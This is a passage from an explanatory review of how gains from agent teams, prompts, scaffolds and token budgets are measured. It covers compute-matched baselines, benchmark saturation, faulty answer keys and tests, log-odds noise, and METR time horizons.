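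Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes their votes even less useful. Liu and colleagues find that a team beats a single agent with the same total budget only if performance improves faster with more agents than with more compute for one agent. They tested the theory only in simulations and cite Kim and colleagues as real-world evidence for it, so the theory makes losses at high baselines more plausible but does not add a second observation of them.

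### Giving the single agent the same budget

A team usually makes many more model calls than a single agent, but a single agent could also use extra calls. The best-known method is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over independent solutions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls for comparisons that match compute. Under this rule, a team gets credit for a gain only if it beats a single-agent method that uses at least as much compute. A gain is ruled out if a single-agent method does as well with no more compute than the team.

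The number of tokens a debate uses is easy to underestimate, because each agent reads the others' messages as well as the question. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a debate among five agents over three rounds used as many tokens as about 22 single answers. The debate scored 56.7% on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in scores is well within the noise, so the result gives no reason to use the extra tokens on a debate.

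*PACE* is mainly an audit of nine published studies with 516 team configurations. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, the average score was 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents, and 74.7% for a vote over the answers those agents gave before debating. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.2 points lower than the vote, which took less computation. Across the five studies that reported both kinds of baseline, 53 of the teams' 123 wins over a single answer disappeared when the baseline was a vote or something similar.

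| Single-agent baseline | Comparisons | Average difference (team minus single agent) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several sampled answers | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A matched budget, such as equal thinking tokens | 114 | −1.2 points |

The last two groups together average −4.2 points, and all eight studies in them have a negative average. A model that allows for differences between studies gives an estimate of −0.195 in log-odds, with an interval from −0.323 to −0.067. However, the studies are not a random sample, because six of the nine set out to audit teams sceptically. The model's range for a new study is −0.515 to +0.125, so a positive result would not be surprising.

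The overall effect has the same sign in percentage points and in log-odds, but the sign can differ between the two scales for parts of the data. For nine models on SWE-bench Verified, taken from Kim and colleagues, centralized teams were on average 1.7 points worse than single agents but 0.056 better in log-odds. Six of the nine models did worse in a team, but GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, a log-odds gain of 1.98, which was large enough to make the log-odds average positive.

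Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit also looked for the threshold, using a regression that allowed the relation between baseline and gain to change at some point, and found no such break. Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens. Teams were 7.7 points ahead at 100 tokens, when the reasoning was often unfinished, but single agents led from 500 tokens upwards, whatever the baseline.

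Kim and colleagues tried to match compute by giving each team's agents fewer steps, so that the total equaled the single agent's. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every system. But they also report that hybrid teams had a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, with almost equal success rates, which implies that the hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens. If the steps were matched, some of the losses on sequential tasks come from dividing a fixed budget among several agents, and a team with a larger budget might lose less.

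### A test with simulated customers

In all six benchmarks in the original study, agents work without a user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in October 2026 on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models, comparing a single agent with a centralized team of three. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the company's rules.

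Yang and Shi matched compute more strictly than the original study did. They gave the agents in a team one shared limit on the tokens they could write in a conversation, based on the single agent's use. They did not match the tokens read, because the single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalized teams for having several copies of the same instructions.

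They also avoided the false slope from noise by relating each gain to an index of the model's capability measured on other kinds of task, rather than to the baseline from the same conversations.

In the main analysis, the teams scored 28 points lower on average than the single agents, with an interval from −44 to −12. They did worse in 12 of the 13 pairings of a model and a business that passed the researchers' technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two pairings where the 45% rule predicts a gain, the teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the teams at best matched the single agents, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

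These results contradict the half of the rule under which teams help weak agents, at least for this design. They provide little evidence on whether gains shrink as models get better. The estimated slope was −0.41, in the direction Kim and colleagues would expect, but its interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68 because results varied so much between models and businesses.

The results also depended on which model played the customer. In the tied pairing, whose baseline was close to 45%, the team gained 10 points when the benchmark's default model played the customer instead of the model Yang and Shi had chosen.

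The design had a fault that probably hurt the teams. The orchestrator was not given the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's requested changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had committed in advance to fixing this kind of problem and running the experiment again. They built the fix but did not rerun the full experiment, so the 28-point loss applies to this particular team, and a better-designed one might lose less.

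## Leaderboards and prompt optimisation near the top score

Ceiling effects do not explain the losses of agent teams, but they are a common explanation for small gains on older benchmarks, where the best models all score above 90%. To rely on that explanation, one needs to know the test's real limit and whether models further below it gain more from the same technique.

### When the best models tie

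Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) studied saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They distinguish saturated benchmarks from stagnated ones, where the best models tie well below the highest score the test seems to allow. Scores on a stagnated benchmark may spread out again when a new kind of model appears.

Their saturation index uses the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, the fifth best, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

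SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the gap between the two scores. The index is 1 when the top five models tie exactly, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE.

If the best model scores 97% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and the fifth best scores 95%, SE is 4.6 percentage points and the index is 0.83. The textbook formula for the standard error divides by n instead of √n, which gives 0.76 points. The same gap is then 2.6 standard errors wide, and the index is 0.001. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate their analysis, but as a result a test can have a high index and still separate its best models. When they used n instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band on a five-band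 scale from "very low" to "very high".

With the default formula, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. The average was 0.51 for benchmarks under two years old and 0.60 for those over five, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests had lower indexes, partly because the formula includes the number of questions, n. Benchmarks that keep their questions private did no better than public ones, but there were only four of them.

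A high index is a good reason to doubt small gains. If a test cannot separate five leading models, it probably cannot detect a one-point gain from a better prompt. But a high index is not evidence of a ceiling effect, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) compares the index with the best score on each benchmark for several types of task. The maths benchmarks with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one had a high index.

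Majumdar's explanation is that some tasks have a limit that no model can pass, equal to the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. If a story's score depends on a reader's taste and the prompt does not mention that taste, a larger model cannot work it out. An enhancement that supplies missing facts, such as a search tool, can raise the limit, but pre-training a larger model cannot. The theory expresses the limit in units of information, so it does not predict the score at which writing models should stop improving. Stagnation could also explain the ties on writing benchmarks.

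### Model size on MMLU-Pro and MATH

A leaderboard can also show how much model size still matters on each test. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, combined about 5,000 results from public leaderboards with about 2,000 new ones. For each model size and date, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. For 13-billion-parameter models, this score rose over the study period from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

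They concluded that larger models keep their advantage on MMLU-Pro, while small models have nearly caught up on MATH. In their fitted model, each unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count adds 0.76 log-odds on MATH and 0.47 on MMLU-Pro in the latest period. The table uses these slopes to compare a 13-billion-parameter model with one ten times larger, assuming natural logarithms.

| | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
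|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 52% |
| 130 billion parameters | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| Gain in points | 4.9 | 24.2 |
| Relative error reduction | 82% | 50% |
| Log-odds gain | 1.75 | 1.08 |

In percentage points, the larger model's advantage is five times as big on MMLU-Pro as on MATH, but in both error reduction and log-odds it is bigger on MATH. The two intervals do not overlap, so by the interval test the comparison depends on the measurement scale. The finding that size no longer matters much on MATH therefore applies to the gap in percentage points.

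The same enhancement can add more points on one test than on the other because scores rise faster with model size on that test. At these slopes, an enhancement equivalent to doubling the parameters would add 8 points to the smaller model's score on MMLU-Pro and 2.4 points on MATH. A 3-point gain is equivalent to 2.6 times the parameters on MATH but only 1.3 times on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the best models that developers had trained further, for example by fine-tuning. The base models scored close to the best models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on MATH Level 5. MMLU-Pro had more headroom, so a score limit cannot explain why further training added little there. More probably, MMLU-Pro depends on facts that a model has to learn during pre-training.

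Model size can mean parameter count or pre-training compute. On MATH Level 5, the best scores among newly released models rose mainly for models with a lot of pre-training compute, with little sign of progress at lower compute. A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train, so the good results of 13-billion-parameter models do not show that low-compute models have caught up.

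### Faulty questions and the true limit

The log-odds in the table assume that a model could score 100%. Several recent audits estimate how common errors that prevent a perfect score are.

*KisMATH* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to check 1,000 randomly chosen GSM8K test problems. The researchers examined the problems where o3 disagreed with the answer key and reported 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions, a fault rate of 2%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K problems to several leading models and read every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 as badly written, including one that mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty, and corrected the answer to another. That is a fault rate of 9%, although their introduction gives 5%. Both methods miss any faulty question on which the models agree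 with the key.

Neither rate directly gives the highest possible score. A perfect model loses a mark when the answer key is wrong, but it may not lose one when a question is ambiguous, because it can read the question as its writer did. Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K at the time of this second audit, which could not have happened if 9% of the questions were impossible to get right.

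Fault rates differ greatly between tests. Vendrow and colleagues found only 2 bad questions out of 270 in the high-school maths part of MMLU, though the rate may differ in its dozens of other subjects. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed by hand 200 tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found faults in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of the faulty tasks in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 as they were.

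Such errors can change a comparison between two models' gains. Suppose an enhancement raises a small model's score from 60% to 70% and a large model's from 94% to 96%. The table shows the log-odds gains, calculated as before using ln(p/(A − p)) to adjust for an upper limit A.

| Upper limit | Small model, 60% to 70% | Large model, 94% to 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 98% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
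| 97% | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| 96.5% | 0.47 | 1.63 |

If the answer key has no errors, the two models gain almost the same amount. If 3% of its answers are wrong, the large model's gain is more than twice the small model's. An error in the assumed maximum score can therefore make a steady gain look like a growing one, or hide a growing one.

Removing the faulty questions is safer than guessing the limit. With 3% of GSM8K's questions removed, the large model's scores become 96.9% and 99.0%, and the ordinary log-odds gain is 1.12, the same as in the table. Removing them also prevents a model from scoring above the limit by memorising wrong answers.

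Errors in the answer key do not explain all the remaining failures. On most of the 15 benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model got every question right. Models therefore still had some room to improve on those tests, so a lack of room was not the only reason for the small gains.

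#### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified uses automated software tests instead of an answer key. Some of these tests accept wrong fixes, which inflates scores, and others reject correct fixes, which lowers the highest score a model can reach.

OpenAI had three annotators rate each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept the 500 without major problems. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites an audit in which 13.6% of the tasks still had a mismatch between the problem description and the code change meant to solve it. If a test checks something the description never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message, a model can solve the stated problem and still fail.

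SWE-bench Verified's tests can be too weak. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), so a fix that breaks something elsewhere in the software can pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that agents can pass 5.3% of the tasks without fixing the problem, which inflates their performance by 2.3%.

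*SWE-ABS* (2026) used a more aggressive audit, which led to a much larger correction. Its method first adds tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests do not exercise. It then generates plausible but wrong fixes and writes tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously accepted fixes from the top 30 leaderboard entries, and all 30 changed rank. Some of the rejected fixes may have been correct, although the method tries to avoid tests that depend on details of the reference solution.

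If the 20% figure is right, a model that scores 75% has solved only about 60% of the tasks. It therefore has more headroom than its score suggests, but it can't gain all of it because overly narrow tests reject some correct solutions. A small gain by such a model is weak evidence about a ceiling until someone fixes both the tests that accept wrong solutions and those that reject correct ones.

### Noise in log-odds

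Log-odds correct for the lack of room near the top, but they also magnify random error there. A score of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the score changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error in log-odds is

1/√(np(1 − p))

For GSM8K's 1,319 questions this gives:

| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds |
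|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.055 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 0.126 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.277 |

A score near the top is more precise when measured in percentage points but less precise in log-odds. Five extra correct answers add 0.015 to the log-odds at 50% accuracy and 0.08 at 95%.

The rise from 94% to 96% is 26 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the log-odds gain of 0.43 has a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.78. After removing the 3% of faulty questions, the gain is 1.12, with a standard error of 0.32. Comparing the enhanced and unenhanced models question by question is usually more precise, because they tend to get many of the same questions right or wrong.

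Comparing the gains of two models adds more noise. If one model scores about 50% and the other about 95%, the difference between their log-odds gains has a standard error of 0.19, so one gain could be 0.2 larger than the other by chance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions. The random baseline errors that can create a false slope are also largest, in log-odds, for the strongest models.

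### Does headroom predict the gain?

If lack of headroom explains small gains, models with more headroom should gain more. Gong and Wen (2026) tested this in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, using logs from three prompt optimisers. These programs repeatedly rewrite a prompt to try to improve its score. They had run on 11 benchmarks with five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The main dataset has 2,095 changes in accuracy, each measured from one prompt to its rewrite.

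The rank correlation between headroom and gain was 0.047 (p = 0.053). Gong and Wen concluded that ceiling effects contributed only slightly to the differences between tasks. Task type explained only 0.3% of the variation after controlling for headroom. Nearly all the variation between individual rewrites was unrelated to either headroom or task type.

However, the test concerns single rewrites, while a ceiling limits the total gain. Suppose one rewrite in 20 helps and the other 19 change nothing. If the useful rewrite adds 10 points for a model at 60% and 1 point for a model at 97%, the total gains differ tenfold, but the rank correlation across all the rewrites would be close to zero because almost all of them are ties. The maths benchmarks in the study had an average baseline of 97%, so no sequence of rewrites could raise the average by more than 3 points. A near-zero correlation therefore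 does not rule out a ceiling effect on the final gain.

Headroom limits how much a prompt can add, but it does not by itself make a prompt useful. A small check in the same study illustrates the second point. Gong and Wen gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a prompt with explicit reasoning steps and an answer marker. The model's accuracy rose from 28% to 60% on 25 GSM8K problems. On 25 problems about joining the last letters of words, it rose only from 0% to 4%, a single question, even though there was more headroom.

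Some rewrites also lowered scores. Adding instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with a loss of 10 points on the maths tests, most of it on MultiArith. The instructions may not have caused the loss, because the optimisers may have added them when a prompt was already failing.

### Plateaus below the limit

A series of prompts can stop improving well below the maximum score on a test. In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) describes writing more than 40 prompts for a competition in which a model decides whether one algebraic equation always implies another. On 400 problems, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 60% without help and 79% with the best prompt. Longer prompts were often worse, and the model scored 54% with the longest one in a smaller trial.

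The test's limit did not cause the plateau, since the strongest model in the competition's official results scored 90% on hard problems without any such prompt. Part of the gain was also not real, because on the official problems the prompt that had scored 79% did worse than no prompt, while a simpler one that had scored 72% still helped. Choosing the best of 40 prompts on one set of problems tends to favour prompts that happen to suit those problems. A small gain on the official problems may therefore reflect an inflated earlier gain rather than a ceiling.

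Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tried to estimate how much better the best possible prompt would be. They worked with one model, Qwen3-8B, on six benchmarks, in three steps:

1. They collected short instructions that might improve the model's answers, such as "no filler words", by asking a language model for suggestions, searching the web and extracting changes from another optimiser's prompts.
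2. They combined the instructions that helped into one prompt, adding them in order of usefulness and keeping the version with the best score.
3. They estimated how many useful instructions they had not found, and extended the curve of score against number of instructions to include them.

The estimate in step 3 uses a method that ecologists developed to count animal species. If many instructions appear only once in repeated searches, there are probably many more to find. With S instructions found, of which f₁ appeared once and f₂ twice, the estimated total is S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)). If the searches find 50 instructions, 20 of them once and 10 twice, the estimate is about 67.

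The extended curve did not exceed the previous best score on five of the six benchmarks, and it rose by only one point on the sixth. The final prompts scored between 36% on the AIME maths competition and 71% on LiveBench, so most of the room for improvement remained. For this model, a small further gain from prompting would reflect the limits of these instructions rather than the limit of the test.

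The estimated maximum is less reliable than the word "bound" suggests. When Spangher and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of each search, later scores exceeded the estimated maximum 27% of the time, compared with the 5% that a 95% bound allows. Requiring the maximum to be at least as high as the best score so far, and using at least eight points per fit, cut this to 2.4% over the next eight instructions, though the rate was still 8.9% on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The estimate also depends on where the instructions come from. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 when Qwen3-8B suggested them and 1,061 when a much stronger model did. The search does not cover changes of tone or persona.

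The comparison with GEPA, an existing optimiser, shows that an apparent plateau can be misleading. On HotpotQA, GEPA's score seemed to level off, rising from 40% with 600 model calls to 53% with 2,400 and 57% with 16,700. The new method reached 64% with the same 16,700 calls. Two more GEPA runs with that many calls scored 41% and 40%, so a single run could have shown a large gain or almost none.

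The same work includes an experiment with 14 models, from 1.2 to 73 billion parameters. One model labels texts according to a written criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model sees some of the labels and tries to write down the criterion. Spangher and colleagues did this for 1,270 criteria, mostly from creative writing, humour and similar fields, and measured how well the second model's version reproduced the labels and whether this improved with the models' general ability. The experiment did not measure gains in benchmark scores.

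For 884 criteria, results were still improving among the strongest models. For 321, they had already reached a satisfactory level, and for 65 they levelled off below it. The boundaries between these groups are uncertain, since 163 criteria had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group when the researchers resampled the data. But all 65 also stayed below the satisfactory level with GPT-5.6, which is much stronger than the 14 models.

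Many of the 65 criteria, such as whether a joke works as parody, depend on knowing a social group or an audience. Earlier studies measured human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or well on 28. The plateaus on those 28 cannot come from a limit in the task, because people do better on the same criteria.

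## Agent scaffolds measured by the length of task completed

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. Unlike a percentage, this measure has no top score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon.

METR times skilled people on automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model in a scaffold then attempts each task several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured in human time, at which the model would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR also publishes an 80%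 horizon, which is shorter because higher reliability requires easier tasks.

### From log-odds to hours

For each model, METR fits a straight line to the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length. If t is the human time for a task, h the 50% horizon and p the success rate, the line is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k · log₂(h/t)

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by k. When the task length t equals h, the log-odds is 0, so the model succeeds half the time.

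Suppose an enhancement adds d to the log-odds at every task length. The new horizon h′ is the length at which the enhanced model's log-odds is 0:

k · log₂(h/h′) + d = 0, so h′ = h · 2^(d/k)

If d is 1, the horizon quadruples when k is 0.5 but only doubles when k is 1. As with the compute-equivalent gain, the slope is in the exponent, so a modest gain can become very large when the slope is shallow.

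METR's slopes are uncertain enough for this to matter. In a March analysis, METR (2026) fitted several curves to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. The first two columns below follow from that analysis, and the formula gives the other two.

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope k | Horizon multiplied by (if d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
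| Its own slope | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 0.41 | 5.4 |
| One slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 0.58 | 3.3 |

Of the curves METR tried, the one with a shared slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope, equal gains in log-odds multiply every model's horizon by the same factor. If slopes differ, an enhancement that adds 0.8 to the log-odds doubles the horizon of a model whose slope is 0.8 and quadruples the horizon of one whose slope is 0.4.

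An enhancement can shorten the measured horizon while improving the model. METR refitted Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results are strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. A scaffold that only prevented careless mistakes on short tasks would therefore look harmful on the 50% horizon and very helpful on the 80% horizon.

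Horizons can also be compared in hours or as ratios. Doubling a 10-minute horizon adds 10 minutes, while doubling a 10-hour horizon adds 10 hours. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, which shows these gains as equal, but a firm that wants to hand over longer jobs may care about the hours added.

A large proportional increase in the horizon can correspond to a small change in success rate. With a slope of 0.58, doubling the horizon raises success to 64% on tasks that the model used to pass half the time. With a slope of 0.41, it raises success only to 60%.

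Errors in the human times matter less for measuring enhancements than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task time were wrong by the same factor, the ratio between a model's horizons with and without a scaffold would not change. The ratio would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

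### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon has no maximum, but every task suite has a longest task. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the human time for the rest. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours.

METR can set an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to establish because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate of its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of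 five research-engineering tasks.

On METR's suite, the ceiling effect makes horizon estimates near the suite's upper limit very imprecise rather than compressing scores. If a scaffold doubled a 12-hour horizon, the suite could hardly confirm it.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

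METR published a further update on 20 November. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but many have no automatic test of success, and progress on tasks with such tests may not carry over to those without.

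### METR's comparisons of scaffolds

METR mostly uses two general scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals before the agent takes the best one. AI companies have put far more work into their own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so METR's time horizons might understate what the models can do.

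In February, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier runs of the same models in ReAct and Triframe. It resampled the task results many times, recalculated the horizons each time and counted how often each scaffold had the longer horizon.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Share of samples in which the company's scaffold won |
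|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The result for Opus 4.5 was almost an exact tie. Codex probably did worse than Triframe, but not by a statistically significant amount. METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without seeing major improvements. Commercial scaffolds gave about zero gain across these generations, so there was no gain that could shrink or grow.

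These comparisons can miss moderate gains. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. With a slope of 0.58, a horizon 1.5 times as long corresponds to a rise in success from 50% to 58%, which would be hard to detect with so few long tasks.

Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per attempt in both scaffolds. To check whether token budgets had held the commercial scaffolds back, METR reran the model in Claude Code with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also noticed behaviour better suited to a conversation than to an unattended test. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was present, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to a poor plan until the end.

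*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (ICML 2026) also found small differences in success. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between coding scaffolds, and nearly all the intervals included zero. If the tasks had METR's slope of 0.58, an 8-point gain from 50% would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The number of tokens per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40.

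### The same scaffolds on weaker and stronger models

Starace's experiment on general-assistant tasks shows more clearly whether the gain depends on the model, because it ran the same scaffolds on five models. The table compares ReAct with a scaffold in which one role plans, one acts and one rates the answer. It covers the harder tasks and excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. The tasks have no measured human times, so the last column uses METR's shared slope of 0.58 to show roughly what each gain would mean in terms of time horizon.

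| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Gain in points | Log-odds gain | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 19.3 | 0.81 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 22.1 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 27.9 | 1.40 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 5.8 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 1.6 | 0.09 | 1.1 |

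Among the Claude models, the gain grows with capability on every measure in the table. However, none of the three intervals contains another, so some measurement scale would reverse the order of the gains. The two models with the highest baselines, both from other companies, gained least. Starace concluded that a model's family matters more than its capability.

The growth within the Claude family also depends on how the analysis treats the spoiled runs. When Starace counted them as failures, the gain was 11.2 points for Haiku (95% interval 2.3 to 20.2), 9.7 for Sonnet and 14.0 for Opus (6.2 to 22.1). These gains differ too little to establish a trend. ReAct also used a different set of tools from the other scaffolds, so the gain does not come only from how the scaffold organises the work.

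On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But as in Wang and Huang's experiment, a single scaffold distorted the gap. Requiring the model to write a complete plan before using any tools cut Haiku's score from 45.9% to 23.4%, raised Sonnet's from 66.0% to 79.5%, and left Opus's at about 83%. Because Haiku's score fell and Sonnet's rose, the scaffold's effect on the two models differs on every measurement scale.

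Opposite effects like these are common. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, used a public leaderboard with 18 models and eight agent benchmarks to plot how log-odds and cost changed when each model moved from a general scaffold to one built for the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, the specialised scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper. On GAIA, the benchmark that Starace used, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order. Uniform and mixed results were about equally common across the benchmarks. The researchers suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, but say their data cannot show it.

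### Token budgets and the length of tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave weaker and stronger models the same increase in token budget and described the results in *More compute, more capability*. A bigger budget is a simple enhancement that lets the agent work for longer before the test stops it. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of 6. The strongest models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7.

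With METR's slope of 0.58, the second result would raise the strongest models' success on 14-hour tasks from about 44% to 80%. AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved success rates by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger token budget. Each time the horizon at the small budget doubles, the horizon at the large budget therefore grows about 3-fold (2^1.6), so the factor gained from the extra tokens grows about 1.5-fold. This gain more than compounds, by the definition used for training compute.

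Part of the growth comes from the test's ceiling on tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a human takes on the task, and that hour-long tasks take millions of tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore stops strong models on long tasks they might otherwise finish, while weak models fail for other reasons and would benefit less from a larger budget. An earlier AISI study that compared models in the same type of scaffold also suggested that some models can use large budgets better than others.

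METR's result with Claude Code does not contradict this, because METR used different tasks and its smaller budget was already 8 million tokens. Together, the two results suggest that extra tokens matter most when the existing limit cuts attempts short.

### Putting tasks and models on one measurement scale

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Item response models, the source of the argument for log-odds, instead estimate difficulty from the test results, so a task is hard if few models solve it. They place tasks and models on the same scale, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* calls an unobservable continuum.

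On a test that mixes very easy and very hard questions, like the one in the earlier example, a gain that is constant in log-odds may not be constant in the average score. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the two halves differ in difficulty by 6 log-odds. An enhancement adds exactly 1 to every model's log-odds of success on every task.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average score | Gain in points | Log-odds gain of the average |
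|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% to 73.1% | 0.2% to 0.7% | 25.1% to 36.9% | 11.8 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 95.3% to 98.2% | 4.7% to 11.9% | 50.0% to 55.1% | 5.1 | 0.20 |
| Strong | 99.8% to 99.9% | 50% to 73.1% | 74.9% to 86.5% | 11.6 | 0.77 |

Testing only the weak and medium models would suggest that the gain shrinks with capability, while testing only the medium and strong ones would suggest that it grows. Converting the averages to log-odds does not resolve this. The medium model gains little because it already completes nearly all of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

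Real tasks of the same length differ in this way too. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A small improvement would show up mainly in the tasks with mixed results.

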